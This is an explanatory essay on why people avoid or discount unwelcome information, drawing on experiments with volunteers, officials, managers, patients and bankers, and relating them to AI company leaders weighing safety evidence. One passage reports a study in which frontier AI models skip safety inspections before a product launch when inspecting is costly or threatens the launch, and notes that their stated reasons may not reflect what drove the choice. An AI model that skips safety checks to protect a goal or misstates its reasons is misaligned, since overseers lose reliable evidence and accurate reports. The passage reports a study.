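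Participants in the same earlier experiment decided alone and could do nothing about the unpleasant event, and 52% avoided the information. In the Nottingham experiment, where knowing reduced the harm, 29% avoided it overall. The two experiments differed in other ways too, but the gap is consistent with people avoiding news less when they can use it.

#### Who follows the group

Sonderegger and colleagues also asked each person what she would do if none of the others avoided the news, if 20% did, and so on up to 100%. They then carried out one randomly chosen member's answer for the share of others who had actually avoided the news, so everyone had a reason to answer honestly.

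| How the person responds to the others | Share of participants |
|---|---|
| Always finds out | 42% |
| Always avoids | 9% |
| Avoids only if enough others avoid | 21% |
| Avoids only if few others avoid | 19% |
| Switches back and forth | 9% |

The increase in avoidance came mainly from the followers, who avoid the news when enough others do, as Bénabou's theory predicts. Nearly as many people did the opposite, a possibility his model leaves out. To explain their behavior, Sonderegger and colleagues suppose that feelings change fastest around some reference point, such as the line between a tolerable hour and a bad one.

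Suppose a woman values silence at 50 and thinks silence and screams are equally likely. Her feelings equal the cube root of the value she expects, with zero as her reference point. If everyone else looks, screams are worth −10 to her if she stays ignorant and −5 if she looks. If she stays ignorant, she expects 20 on average and feels 2.71. If she looks, she has an even chance of feeling 3.68 or −1.71, which averages 0.99, so she would rather not know.

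If nobody else looks, the screams are worth −90 when she stays ignorant and −85 when she looks. Without the news she expects −20 and feels −2.71. With it she feels either 3.68 or −4.40, an average of −0.36. She looks because she is already miserable and the answer might be a relief. Some people may respond to a frightening AI race this way, becoming more eager for evidence as their colleagues seem to lose interest.

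The researchers drew simulated groups of 13 from the participants' answers to see how different mixtures of people would behave. A group of only followers could settle with everyone informed or everyone ignorant, depending on what its members expected of each other. When people who always avoid made up 10% of the group, the median outcome was 22% avoidance. When they made up 20%, it was 100% avoidance. Groups of people who go against the others never ended up all informed or all ignorant.

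Complete ignorance could not last in a group with the same mix of people as the real participants, because 42% of them look at the information regardless of what the others do. An organisation may have a different mix. If the people who always look resign or lose influence, those who remain could settle into complete ignorance.

### Whether bad news counts for less

In all these experiments people could decline the news. Other experiments test motivated discounting by giving people news they cannot refuse and measuring how far they change their minds. In *The Good News-Bad News Effect*, David Eil and Justin Rao (2011) had students take an IQ test and rate one another's looks, then told each student whether she ranked above or below particular members of her group. Students responded to good news roughly as probability theory requires, but they responded to bad news more weakly and less predictably.

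Möbius, Niederle and colleagues (2022), in *Managing Self-Confidence*, asked students how likely they were to be in the top half on an IQ quiz and then gave them hints that were correct three times out of four. A student who starts at 50% should move to 75% after a good hint and 25% after a bad one. On average students moved too little in both cases, and less after bad hints than after good ones.

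Later work casts doubt on how general this asymmetry is. *Good News and Bad News Are Still News* (Coutts, 2019) compared beliefs about people's own ability, about events that would earn them money, and about events in which they had no stake. If wishful thinking caused the asymmetry, it should have disappeared when people had no stake, but Coutts found no such difference between the settings.

A different objection applies to a popular method in psychology, which can make a sensible revision look like optimism. Participants estimate their own risk of some misfortune, learn how common it is in the population, and then estimate again. Suppose a non-smoker believes that 40% of people get a certain disease and that her own risk is half the average, so she answers 20%. She then learns that the true average is 30% and sensibly lowers her estimate to 15%. Because 30% is higher than her original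 20%, the method counts it as bad news, and she seems to have ignored a warning. Burton, Harris and colleagues (2022), in *Optimism Where There Is None*, used the method with neutral events and still found apparent optimism.

This statistical problem does not affect the experiments by Eil and Rao or by Möbius and colleagues, who could calculate the correct response to each piece of news. Their results may be sound for beliefs about one's own intelligence and looks, but they are weak evidence that everyone discounts bad news about everything.

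Groups may distort news, so their members can be wrong even if they draw reasonable conclusions from what they hear. Sonderegger and colleagues cite an experiment by Suvorov and others in which people were more likely to tell their group about good feedback on their own investment ability than about bad feedback. The groups became overconfident, and those with low ability invested badly as a result.

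### Lenders, AI advice and AI models

In a recent experiment on the wiggle room problem, Alex Chan of Harvard Business School asked participants to act as loan officers and divide a real $10,000 loan between two unemployed borrowers. An AI system had rated one borrower as low risk and the other as high risk. The Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute* reports that about 80% of participants chose to see the ratings, but only about 45% chose to see an explanation of them when they could.

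Some participants earned a larger bonus if the loan was repaid. They were more eager than others to see the ratings and more likely to avoid the explanations, especially if they knew that the explanations might involve race and gender. In a version that drew attention to checking for fairness, they skipped the explanations about 10 percentage points more often than people with neutral pay. The gap nearly disappeared when Chan replaced the borrowers' demographic details with arbitrary ones, which is good evidence that some people avoided the explanations because of what they might learn about discrimination.

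Chan also found avoidance that had no such motive. In a second experiment, people said how much they would pay to learn whether a two-year gap in employment had caused a borrower's high-risk rating. They then learned that the borrower had spent those years studying for a professional certificate. This made the explanation more valuable, because they could now disregard a rating based on the gap. Yet the amount they offered fell by 25.6%, because they did not see how they could use the explanation. It rose, by 23.7%, only when Chan guided them through the reasoning.

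AI models may soon make many of the decisions about which checks to run. *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (Tafveez, 2026) tested whether four models would look up safety evidence before launching a product. In each scenario, a successful launch earned 100 points, a failure after launch lost 150, and cancelling earned nothing. OpenAI's o3 looked up the evidence 48% of the time, its GPT-5.5 68%, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 72% and Claude Opus 4.8 96%.

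The point penalty for inspecting explains much of the skipping. In one set of scenarios, all four models inspected every time when they lost no points for it and it created no further duties. When inspecting lost them 60 points, the rates ranged from 18% for o3 to 72% for Opus 4.8. Skipping can be the right decision with that penalty. If every undetected problem led to a failed launch, inspecting would be worthwhile only when the chance of a problem was above 40%. But raising the stated chance of a problem from 10% to 70% increased inspection surprisingly little, by at most 21 percentage points.

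Tafveez then looked for something like willful ignorance by adding a duty to fix whatever the inspection found. With free inspection, a duty that might also delay or cancel the launch cut o3's inspection rate from 100% to 40%. Without the threat of cancellation, the rate was 86%. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 inspected every time under the cancellation threat. The models mostly avoided costs and threats to the launch, and showed little sign of preferring not to know. Tafveez coded none of their written reasons as strategic ignorance, but this is weak evidence because a model's explanation may omit what influenced its choice.

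### Small stakes and volunteers

In the original wiggle room game, fairness costs a player $1. Most of Exley and Kessler's subjects had only 10 cents to lose, and the results were similar when the researchers multiplied the stakes by ten. This shows that the behaviour isn't limited to trivial sums, but it is little evidence about decisions that are worth billions of dollars or could kill people. Theory does not settle whether avoidance would be more or less common at those stakes. Brunnermeier and Parker's account implies that people should be more realistic when mistakes do more harm, whereas the herpes tests suggest that more people avoid news when it is more frightening.

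The participants may also differ from executives. Most were students or people who do small online tasks for pay. Those in Nottingham had agreed to take part after learning what kind of experiment it was and could leave at any time, so anyone who found screams very distressing could avoid it. Executives are selected differently, and those who rise to the top of an AI company may be unusually willing to face bad news or unusually good at explaining it away.

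Participants in the Nottingham experiment could also act on what they learned much more easily than people in a company can. Looking lowered the volume automatically, so they didn't have to persuade a colleague or give up any money. A chief executive who learns that a model is dangerous still has to decide whether to delay it, and may have to defend the delay to investors. Unlike officials and managers, the participants had no careers invested in the outcome and no staff to decide what information reached them. Researchers have run similar experiments with some officials and managers.

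## Experiments with officials and managers

Officials and managers misread unwelcome figures about as often as ordinary citizens do. There is much less evidence that they refuse to look at such figures, and in one large experiment in Brazil almost all participants wanted the information. The studies involved mayors, councillors, development officials and shop managers, and the information covered topics such as school programmes and sales rankings. None of the studies was about catastrophic AI risk.

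### Mayors who paid for research

Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021), in *How Research Affects Policy*, tested whether 764 Brazilian municipal officials, almost half of them mayors, would give up lottery tickets to learn the result of a study. The officials first guessed how much a programme for young children would raise test scores in their own town. Their average guess was about 0.42 standard deviations, roughly twice the gain from an extra year of high school in Brazil. Each official had 100 tickets in a lottery for a trip to the United States, and could give up some of them to learn what a trial of such a programme had found in Colombia, Jamaica or the United States.

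The officials offered an average of 45 tickets, worth about $36, for the information, and 99% offered at least something. People who will pay for information would presumably accept it for free, so hardly any of these officials were avoiding it in the sense used here. Officials whose towns had already run such programmes offered more than the others, although they had the most reason to fear learning that the programmes did little.

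The officials also changed their estimates after seeing the results, giving the trial about one-third of the weight and their earlier opinion about two-thirds. After seeing the disappointing result of a large American trial, they lowered their average estimate from 0.42 to 0.35. Hjort and colleagues found little sign that good news moved them more than bad news, though this comparison is not very precise. About 28% gave the same estimate as before, but the experiment recorded answers only to the nearest tenth, so it may have missed small changes.

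A second experiment tested whether information changed policy. From 1,818 mayors who were going to a convention in Brasília, the researchers randomly invited about half to a 45-minute session on reminder letters to taxpayers, a cheap measure that several trials had found effective. Between 15 and 24 months later, 32% of the towns in the control group were sending such letters. Attending the session raised the chance that a mayor's town sent them by 10 percentage points. Because 38% of the invited mayors attended, the average effect across all those invited was about four points.

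The 62% who stayed away may have had reasons other than avoiding the research. The organisers had outdated contact details for some of them, and others had colleagues to meet or different sessions to attend. The lottery tickets suggest that most mayors did want to hear about research, so the attendance figure alone could be misleading.

This is good evidence against the idea that politicians are indifferent to facts, but weaker evidence about how they treat facts that frighten them. A poor result from Jamaica does not threaten a Brazilian mayor's career, and she can respond fairly easily by spending the money on something else, so the theory of dread predicts little avoidance. The head of an AI company who learns that her main product cannot be made safe has much more to lose and no such easy response.

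### Groups that choose what to read

Leaders often decide in groups, and a group may choose what to read differently than its members would alone. In experiments published in 2000, Schulz-Hardt, Frey and colleagues asked groups to make decisions, such as which of two countries to invest in. After reaching a preliminary decision, a group could ask for more articles. A one-sentence summary of each article showed whether it supported or contradicted the decision.

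The more members had favoured the same option before the discussion, the more strongly the group preferred articles that supported it. This was also true when the participants were managers. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues then compared each group's requests with those its members had made on their own. Discussion made groups more one-sided than their members' individual choices would have predicted when everyone agreed, and less one-sided when members really held different views. Greater confidence and commitment accounted for the effect in the agreeing groups.

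Such a preference can be sensible, because a group that has to explain a decision it has already made needs supporting arguments. Kerschreiter, Schulz-Hardt and colleagues (2008), in *Biased Information Search in Homogeneous Groups*, therefore varied what groups expected to do next. They formed 44 groups of three trainee sergeants at a German naval college, and the members of each group agreed on whether Germany should have a professional army. Some groups expected to write an essay defending their position. Others expected to rebut objections to it, for which the opposing articles would be more useful.

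The groups could request any of ten articles, five on each side. On average they asked for 2.34 that supported their view and 0.86 that opposed it. Groups preparing to rebut objections were just as one-sided as the rest. By contrast, groups of school students debating whether to shorten their schooling by a year strongly preferred supporting articles when they had to defend their decision, but chose about equally from both sides when they had to answer objections.

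Kerschreiter and colleagues attribute the difference to confidence, and they tested this explanation in a further experiment. Moderately confident groups adapted their reading to the task, while very confident groups looked for information that supported their view regardless of the task. The leaders of an AI company may be especially prone to this, since people who think the company should stop are unlikely to join it or stay for long.

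The groups in these experiments declined information only in a mild form. Every group had already learned from the summaries that some experts disagreed, so members who left the opposing articles unread were declining only the details. They also left most of the supporting articles unread, probably to save time. A board that asks for three favourable briefings and one critical one is more like these groups than like the people who paid $10 to avoid a herpes test.

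### Misreading unwelcome figures

In most studies of politicians, researchers give them the information and examine what they do with it. For *The Role of Evidence in Politics* (2017), Baekgaard, Christensen and colleagues sent a survey to all 2,445 city councillors in Denmark, and 954 replied. In one question, councillors saw how many parents were satisfied with each of two fictitious schools and were asked which school performed better.

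| | Satisfied parents | Dissatisfied parents |
|---|---|---|
| Public school | 107 | 32 |
| Private school | 47 | 9 |

The private school does better in this version, since 84% of its parents are satisfied, compared with 77% at the public school. The public school can seem better at a glance because it has 107 satisfied parents and the private school has only 47. Some councillors saw the same numbers with the labels swapped, which made the public school the better one. Others saw the schools labelled only "School A" and "School B".

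With the neutral labels, about three-quarters of councillors answered correctly, and their politics made no significant difference. With the real labels, councillors whose views the figures supported most strongly were right 84% to 98% of the time, depending on the version of the question, while those whose views the figures most contradicted were right only 38% to 61%. The results with neutral labels show that this gap did not arise because one political side was worse at arithmetic.

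Many councillors may have stopped working through the numbers too soon, more than they distorted them. A supporter of public schools who sees 107 satisfied parents has the answer she hoped for and little reason to work out a percentage, while a supporter of private schools is more likely to check. If so, the motive affects how closely people examine the numbers, and someone who only recorded whether they had opened the report would miss this effect. The questions were also about imaginary schools, and nobody lost anything by getting them wrong.

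A survey of 1,006 Danish citizens gave similar results, with no statistically significant difference between citizens and councillors. In another experiment, Baekgaard and colleagues gave councillors one, three or five rows of figures comparing public and private rehabilitation services, all favouring the same provider. Contrary to the researchers' expectation, more rows did not reduce the councillors' bias. When the private provider was better, the bias was significantly stronger with five rows than with one. When the public provider was better, it did not change significantly.

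Dahlmann and Petersen, two members of the team, argue in *Politicians reject evidence that conflicts with their beliefs* that evidence eventually affects political attitudes, because few politicians can stay credible enough to win elections while denying clear facts for years. They give global warming as an example. A change that takes years is little help when a warning concerns a disaster that may come within months.

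Having to justify their answers made Danish councillors more biased in an experiment with 889 of them. Some were told that they would have to defend their answer to someone who disagreed. The share of correct answers was lower for the most unwelcome figures than for the most welcome ones, by 35 percentage points without this requirement and 54 points with it. Among ordinary citizens, the requirement seemed to shrink the gap from 51 points to 34, although that change could be due to chance. In a separate experiment, councillors facing such a requirement spent 21% longer looking at the information.

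The increase came from councillors who had been in office for at least five years, while those elected the year before showed no effect. When the figures were unwelcome, the experienced councillors more often based their written answers on something else, such as fairness or staff training. They may have learned to hear a request for reasons as a request to defend their side. Chief executives also spend much of their time defending decisions in public, so they might react the same way, but the experiment included none.

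#### Good and bad results

Vivalt and Coville (2023) examined a subtler error in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?* They recruited 400 people, mostly at workshops and offices of the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank. About a fifth were policymakers, such as government programme officers, and the rest were researchers or staff of aid agencies. Participants estimated how much a programme would increase school enrolment, saw hypothetical results that were better or worse than they expected, and then estimated again.

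Vivalt and Coville found that participants gave good news about 0.17 more weight than bad news. Suppose an official expects an increase of 3 percentage points and then sees evidence for either 5 or 1. If she gave both results a weight of 0.4, she would move to 3.8 after the good result and 2.2 after the bad one. Adding 0.17 to the weight of the good result would move her to about 4.1 instead of 3.8. The difference in weight fell to 0.08 and was no longer statistically significant when Vivalt and Coville kept only answers that lay between the person's first estimate and the new evidence.

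Policymakers started out more optimistic than researchers and more certain of their estimates, although they knew less about the programmes. They did not differ significantly from researchers, aid staff or online volunteers in how they treated good and bad news. The sample included only about 84 policymakers, so the experiment could have missed a modest difference.

The practical effect is small. Vivalt and Coville calculate that after six studies a typical participant would expect an increase of 4.5 percentage points, while an unbiased person with the same starting beliefs would expect 4.1. Since the Brazilian officials showed no clear asymmetry, motivated discounting of research results seems at most limited. The Danish results are much more striking, but they concern an issue on which the councillors had taken sides long before.

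### Remembering a better result

Even people who read bad news correctly may not remember it. In *Persistent Overconfidence and Biased Memory*, Huffman, Raymond and Shvets (2022) studied 239 managers at a chain of food and drink stores. Every quarter the company ranks its managers, sends each one the full table and pays bonuses according to rank. The median bonus is about 22% of basic salary. Senior managers also discuss the results with them, so it is hard for a manager to avoid learning their rank.

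About two months after the managers had received one set of results, the researchers asked them to recall their rank and paid them $1.50 if they were within ten places. 56% remembered a rank more than ten places better than their real one, and 24% remembered one more than ten places worse. On average, the remembered rank was more than 30 places too good. Managers who had done very well remembered their rank accurately. Those in the middle could have erred in either direction, but they too mostly remembered doing better than they had.

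The managers also predicted which fifth of the ranking they would be in next time. For 77 managers with long enough records, Huffman and colleagues compared these predictions with a statistical forecast based on past results. The managers predicted a better result than the forecast in 48% of cases and a worse one in 21%. Those who remembered their past results too favorably were more likely to be overconfident, and overconfidence persisted among experienced managers.

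This link fits the theory that people forget failures to stay hopeful, but does not prove it. A manager who is sure of her ability may instead remember the last table only vaguely and fill in the number that seems likely. In either case, she sincerely believes something false about news she received. An executive who testifies that a safety test went well may be doing the same, so her confidence is poor evidence of what the test found. Overconfident managers in the stores performed no worse than the others, so the error was not obviously harmful there.

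### When preparation wins no votes

Officials may also neglect a warning they understand and remember. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009), Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra compared American election results with government spending on natural disasters. Voters rewarded the president's party for relief after a disaster but not for spending on preparation, although Healy and Malhotra estimated that each dollar spent on preparation prevented about $15 of later damage.

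At that rate, an official who spends $10 million on flood defences prevents $150 million of damage. But her successor benefits if the flood comes after she has left office, and if it comes sooner, voters may never learn how much damage she prevented, though they would have noticed relief payments. She can read, believe and remember every forecast and still have good reason to spend the money on something else. Healy and Malhotra measured what voters did, so this account of an official's reasoning is an inference, though a natural one.

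Brazilian mayors who could not run again were as likely as other mayors to attend the session on tax letters and to start sending them. The letters cost little and bring in money quickly, so a mayor can find them worthwhile without any reward from voters. But preparing for a rare disaster costs money now and may show no benefit for decades, so political incentives matter much more.

The same incentive gives an official who fears blame more reason to avoid information. If acting on an engineer's report about the flood defences would win her no votes, she may prefer not to receive it.

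## What patients and investors do with bad news

Patients and investors usually have more at stake than volunteers in an experiment, because they are making decisions about their own health and money. Clinics, banks and property registers also record what these people do. Many patients decline information about their health, particularly when a test could reveal an incurable disease. The professionals who traded mortgages before the 2008 financial crisis had plenty of information but thought a crash was very unlikely.

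### How many patients avoid information

*Prevalence and predictors of medical information avoidance* (Offer, Oglanova and colleagues, 2025) combined 92 studies and six survey datasets covering 564,497 people in 25 countries. It estimates that about 30% of people avoid medical information or are likely to, though the rate varies by disease.

| Disease | Estimated share avoiding information | 95% confidence interval |
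|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's disease | 41% | 2% to 81% |
| Huntington's disease | 40% | 26% to 55% |
| HIV | 32% | 25% to 39% |
| Cancer | 29% | 23% to 35% |
| Diabetes | 24% | 13% to 36% |

The two diseases at the top are incurable, while patients can manage diabetes for decades. HIV and cancer fall in between, since treatment can prolong life. The theory of dread predicts this order, because knowing is more useful when a doctor can do more to help. James Watson, who co-discovered the structure of DNA, agreed to have his genome sequenced only if the results left out a gene associated with Alzheimer's.

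The pattern is less certain than the percentages suggest, because the confidence intervals overlap and the Alzheimer's figure comes from three studies with 251 participants in total. Offer and colleagues say only that they expect treatability to matter. The diseases also differ in how frightening they are, which mattered in the herpes experiment even though doctors can't cure either type.

Researchers also measured avoidance differently for different diseases. Some counted people who never returned for their HIV results, while others asked people whether they would want a test. People are more willing to take a hypothetical test than a real one, which may be why the estimated avoidance rate for Huntington's is only 40%, even though more than 90% of people at risk don't get tested.

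The study by Yaniv and colleagues offers better evidence that treatability matters, since far more people wanted a genetic test when a treatment existed. Actual testing rates follow a similar pattern. *Optimal Expectations and Limited Medical Testing* (Oster, Shoulson and Dorsey, 2013) collects figures showing that, among people with a family history, about 60% take genetic tests for breast and ovarian cancer and 40% for colon cancer. In one study, only 25% of people with a family history of Alzheimer's were interested in testing. But a cancer gene only raises a person's risk, whereas the Huntington's mutation makes the disease practically certain, so a bad Huntington's result is worse news as well as less useful.

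The 30% average probably overstates avoidance in the strict sense. The Max Planck Society's *One in three people avoid information about their own health* (2025) reports that the researchers counted behavior such as putting off a doctor's appointment as avoidance. Some people who did this may have been short of money or time, and people without health insurance were slightly more likely to avoid information.

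Offer and colleagues also looked at who avoids information and found the strongest correlation with fear of stigma, at 0.36, though this came from only three studies. People also avoided information more if they felt overwhelmed by it, distrusted the medical system or doubted they could manage their own health. These correlations ranged from 0.25 to 0.28 in size, so each of these factors accounts for only about 6% to 8% of the variation in avoidance between people.

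People who found a disease more threatening were, on average, no more or less likely to avoid information about it. This is some evidence against a simple theory that dread causes avoidance, although the correlation ranged from −0.42 to 0.28 in individual studies, so a threat may lead some people to seek information and others to avoid it. If executives resemble patients, the ones most likely to avoid a safety test are those who distrust the evaluators or doubt that they could do anything about a bad result.

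### Living at risk of Huntington's disease

Huntington's disease causes involuntary movements and impairs thinking. Symptoms usually begin between the ages of 30 and 50, and death follows about 20 years later. A child of an affected parent has a 50% chance of inheriting the mutation that causes it. Since 1993, a blood test has been able to show with certainty who has the mutation, which could help people decide when to have children or retire.

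Oster and colleagues studied 1,001 people at risk in the United States and Canada, none of whom had taken the test when they enrolled. Over about ten years, roughly 7% took it, and only 5% did so before they had symptoms. Recruiting only untested people could have lowered these figures, but other studies of people at risk have found similar rates.

The laboratory charged $200 to $300 for the test, and consultations could double the cost. Only 20% of participants called cost an important reason for not testing, and only 8% cited the time it took. 60% said they preferred to live with uncertainty. In an earlier working paper, Oster, Shoulson and Dorsey (2011) estimated that making the test free would raise the testing rate only from 5% to 10%. That estimate depends on their model, but it suggests that most of these people were avoiding the information in the strict sense.

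#### Why hope can outweigh a useful test

Oster and colleagues explain the refusals with Brunnermeier and Parker's theory of hopeful beliefs. Suppose that, with the right plans, a healthy life is worth 1 to a woman at risk and a life with the disease is worth 0. The wrong plans lower either value by 0.9, and she values hope beforehand at 0.8 times the value of the life she expects.

If her risk is 50% and she skips the test, she can believe she is healthy and plan accordingly. Her hope is worth 0.8, and her life has an even chance of being worth 1 or −0.9, which averages 0.05, so her total is 0.85. If she takes the test, her hope is worth 0.4 on average and her life 0.5, for a total of 0.90. The test is therefore worth only 0.05 to her, so a little expense or trouble is enough to put her off. If she did not value hope, the test would be worth 0.45.

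At a risk of 90%, the test is worth 0.09, because planning for a healthy life is much more likely to be a mistake. The participants did become more likely to get tested as doctors saw more signs of the disease, unlike the women who waited longer to see a doctor as their breast cancer symptoms got worse.

Many people also took the test after accepting that they were ill. In this study, 30% of those who acknowledged symptoms had taken it, compared with 75% in another study. They may have wanted proof for a disability claim, and they no longer had any hope to protect. A company might likewise commission a thorough study of a danger only after everyone has admitted that it exists.

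#### Beliefs and plans

Doctors examined the participants regularly but did not tell them what they found. People with few signs of the disease put their risk at about 40% on average, a little below the true figure of about 50%. As the true risk rose towards 100%, participants' average estimate rose only to a little over 50%. Even among those whose signs made the disease practically certain, 11% said they had no chance of having the mutation. Some people may not have noticed their early signs, but Oster and colleagues allowed for this when they calculated the true risk.

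Oster and colleagues tested whether people planned as if they were healthy by comparing them with people who knew they did not have the mutation. The table gives the percentage-point difference in the chance of retiring or making a major financial change within a year.

| Group | Retired | Made a major financial change |
|---|---|---|
| Untested, no signs of the disease | −0.7 | +0.2 |
| Untested, more than 90% likely to have the mutation | +3.2 | +1.2 |
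| Knew they had the mutation | +5.8 | +15.8 |

Untested people with no signs behaved almost exactly like people who knew they were healthy. Those at very high risk still made few financial changes, but they retired more often, so they were not ignoring their condition completely. The survey had no question about what the financial changes were, so it cannot show how much anyone saved. According to the NBER's summary, *Optimal Expectations and Limited Medical Testing* (2012), overly optimistic people may save too little for ill health and leave the government to pay for their care. Oster and colleagues published a corrigendum in 2016, which matters to anyone relying on the exact results.

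#### When the disease hides itself

Huntington's disease may itself prevent people from noticing that they are ill. Klinowski and Paulsen (2013), in *Impaired awareness in Huntington disease*, point out that the disease damages parts of the brain that people need to recognise their own impairments. Neurologists call the loss of this ability anosognosia. Anosognosia can be so severe that a patient with a paralysed arm insists that the arm belongs to the doctor.

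Several studies support this explanation. Huntington's patients overestimate their own abilities but judge other people's accurately, so they understand what the symptoms look like. In another study, researchers followed people who knew they had the mutation, and half of those who developed visible symptoms did not notice them at first. Because they already knew their test results, they had less reason to protect a hope of being healthy.

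Brain damage explains some of the findings better than wishful thinking does. In Oster and colleagues' model, people eventually raise their estimates of their risk as the danger becomes overwhelming, and the share who see no risk never grows. But in the data, that share was highest among people with the most visible signs.

Klinowski and Paulsen accept that psychology also plays a part, particularly among people without the mutation, whose brains the disease has not affected. Impaired awareness does little to explain why healthy young people who know their risk is 50% decline a test. The low testing rate is therefore better evidence of avoidance than the beliefs of people who are already ill. Those beliefs are a poor guide to how a healthy executive would respond to mounting evidence of danger.

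### Collecting HIV results in Malawi

The Huntington's participants said that cost mattered little to them, but nobody tested this by changing the cost. The economist Rebecca Thornton ran such an experiment in rural Malawi, where people who had taken an HIV test had to go to a centre to learn the result. She randomly varied how far they had to travel and how much she paid them for going. *The Demand for, and Impact of, Learning HIV Status* (2008) reports that 34% collected their results without payment, and that even the smallest payment doubled that share.

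Most of the 66% who stayed away when they were offered no money were therefore not determined to stay ignorant. But according to Oster and colleagues, 20% did not collect their results even when they were offered money to do so. This is closer to avoidance in the strict sense, although some may have found the journey too long.

J-PAL (2011), a research centre that runs trials of anti-poverty programmes, suggests that the payments may have worked because they covered travel, helped people stop procrastinating and gave them a reason to go that did not arouse suspicion. A villager could say she went for the money, so her neighbours had less reason to think she feared she was infected. J-PAL's *The Demand for and Impact of Learning HIV Status in Malawi* adds that rapid testing at home raised participation the most. Home testing saves people a journey and leaves less time to worry, so we cannot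 tell from its success which mattered more.

Learning an HIV test result had a limited effect on behaviour. Among sexually active people with HIV, those who learned their status were three times as likely to buy condoms two months later, but they bought only about two more condoms than those who did not. Thornton (2012), in *HIV Testing, Subjective Beliefs and Economic Behavior*, found that after two years, learning the result no longer affected people's beliefs about whether they were infected. Some people may have stopped believing a positive result, but someone who tested negative could also reasonably wonder whether she had caught the virus since.

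### Investors who stop checking

Checking an investment account is free and takes a minute, so declining to look is easier to interpret as avoidance than staying away from a distant clinic. The ostrich effect is investors' habit of checking their accounts less often when they expect bad news. In *The Ostrich Effect*, Karlsson, Loewenstein and Seppi (2009) found that Scandinavian and American investors looked at their portfolios more often when markets were rising than when they were flat or falling.

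In *Financial Attention*, Sicherman, Loewenstein and colleagues (2016) used daily records of log-ins to American retirement accounts and found that log-ins fell by 9.5% after the market declined. Most people who would normally have checked their accounts therefore still did so.

The investors who didn't check their accounts could easily have known that the market was down, and were mainly avoiding learning exactly how much they had lost. Some may have had no plans to trade. Ignoring a bad week may even be sensible for someone who will retire in 30 years, since looking could tempt her to sell at a low price. A chief executive who must soon decide whether to release a model doesn't have that excuse for ignoring a bad safety result.

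Later studies give conflicting evidence about how general the ostrich effect is. Gherzi and colleagues (2014), in *The Meerkat Effect*, found that British investors checked their portfolios more often after both losses and gains, perhaps to monitor a possible threat. Olafsson and Pagel (2017), in *The Ostrich in Us*, found that users of a personal finance app in Iceland logged in more when they had cash and less when they were overdrawn. That fits the ostrich effect, although overdrawn users would seem to have more need to check their balances. Whether people avoid bad news probably depends on who they are and what they could do about it.

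### Bankers who bought houses

During the American housing boom, many of the mortgage securities that banks sold to investors contained subprime loans, which went to borrowers with poor credit. House prices in 20 large metropolitan areas doubled between 2000 and 2006, then fell by more than 30% by 2011. Investors' heavy losses on the loans set off a financial crisis.

Many people assumed that the bankers knew a crash was coming and carried on because they were making money. *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble* (Cheng, Raina and Xiong, 2014), the study that Bénabou cites, tested this by looking at the bankers' personal home purchases.

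The study sampled 400 mid-level managers who worked with mortgage securities, mostly from the attendance list of a 2006 industry conference in Las Vegas. It used public property records to compare them with 400 financial analysts who covered companies outside home building and 400 lawyers who did not specialise in property. The analysts worked for similar firms and also received large bonuses in the boom, so comparing them with the managers helps to rule out that the managers bought houses only because they had become rich.

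If the managers had foreseen the crash, they should have sold homes between 2004 and 2006, or at least avoided buying more. Instead, they were more likely than the other two groups to buy second homes or move to more expensive ones, particularly in Southern California, where the boom was more extreme. Their property investments also did significantly worse. Between 2007 and 2009 they sold many of the homes they had bought during the boom, which suggests that they had expected their high incomes to last.

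This is strong evidence that most of these managers did not secretly expect a crash. They could have hedged by betting against housing in ways the property records would not show, but such bets were difficult and expensive. The study also covered few if any of the top executives, who might have been better or worse informed than the managers.

In emails that later emerged in lawsuits, some mid-level staff called mortgage securities garbage. But a banker could think a particular security was terrible and still expect house prices in general to keep rising. An AI engineer might similarly know that one model is unreliable without believing that AI could cause a catastrophe.

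The study also doesn't show why the managers were optimistic. Cheng and colleagues don't rule out that someone who weighed all the available information sensibly would still have missed the bubble.

### A meltdown with a 5% chance

In August 2005, three years before Lehman Brothers collapsed, the bank's analysts published a report estimating the losses on a pool of subprime loans under five scenarios for house prices, including a crash. *Why Did So Many People Make So Many Ex Post Bad Decisions?* (Foote, Gerardi and Willen, 2012) describes the report.

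| Scenario | Near-term annual change in house prices | Probability | Loss on the loans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two optimistic scenarios | +8% or +11% | 30% together | 1% to 6% |
| Base | +5% | 50% | 1% to 6% |
| Pessimistic | 0% | 15% | 11.1% |
| Meltdown | −5% | 5% | 17.1% |

The analysts understood the consequences of a crash very well. House prices eventually fell further than in the meltdown scenario, and losses on similar loans were later forecast at about 22%. Analysts at other banks also accurately predicted how much investors would lose if prices fell.

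Lehman's analysts underestimated how likely prices were to fall. The economist Robert Shiller calculated that house prices had risen by less than 1% a year after inflation between 1890 and 2004. Lehman's base scenario assumed 5% before inflation, and the analysts gave a 30% chance to growth of 8% or more. At the probabilities they assigned, the two bad scenarios together added only about 2.5 percentage points to the expected loss. Only the meltdown scenario threatened any of the top-rated securities, and the analysts gave it a 5% chance.

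A blogger at Econlib (2013) was bewildered that experts could answer the hard question of what would happen to the investments at given house prices, yet "botch the easy question" of whether prices would keep rising. The second question was easier only in that price history was simple and public. Foote and colleagues note that academic economists also disagreed about whether prices were too high.

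One crash does not prove that 5% was too low, because an event with a 5% chance happens one time in 20. The historical record and what happened when prices began to fall are better evidence that the analysts were too optimistic. Analysts at another bank, JPMorgan, were still convinced well into 2007 that the decline was temporary.

#### Information that few people read

Investors in mortgage securities had detailed information about the loans. Sellers disclosed which borrowers had not documented their income and published monthly data on every loan. Most investors also had software that could estimate their losses if house prices fell. Yet Michael Burry, a fund manager who made almost $1 billion for his fund by betting against the loans, believed that nobody had read the sales documents he studied except him and the lawyers who drafted them.

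It is hard to say whether the others were avoiding bad news or saving time. If they expected house prices to keep rising, a borrower's income would have seemed unimportant, because the lender could recover its money by selling the house. John Paulson, another fund manager, made $15 billion from the crash with no previous experience of mortgages. He relied on a simple chart showing that house prices would have to fall by almost 40% to return to their long-term trend.

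Six of the ten institutions with the largest losses by June 2008 owned businesses that made subprime loans. Bear Stearns executives had put their own money into two of the bank's funds that lost enormous sums on these loans. Like the managers' house purchases, this suggests that the executives believed what they told their customers. Bad incentives may still have contributed. Cheng and colleagues cite many studies showing that banks checked borrowers less carefully when they planned to sell the loans, and argue that such incentives and mistaken beliefs can reinforce each other.

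#### Did they want the danger to be small?

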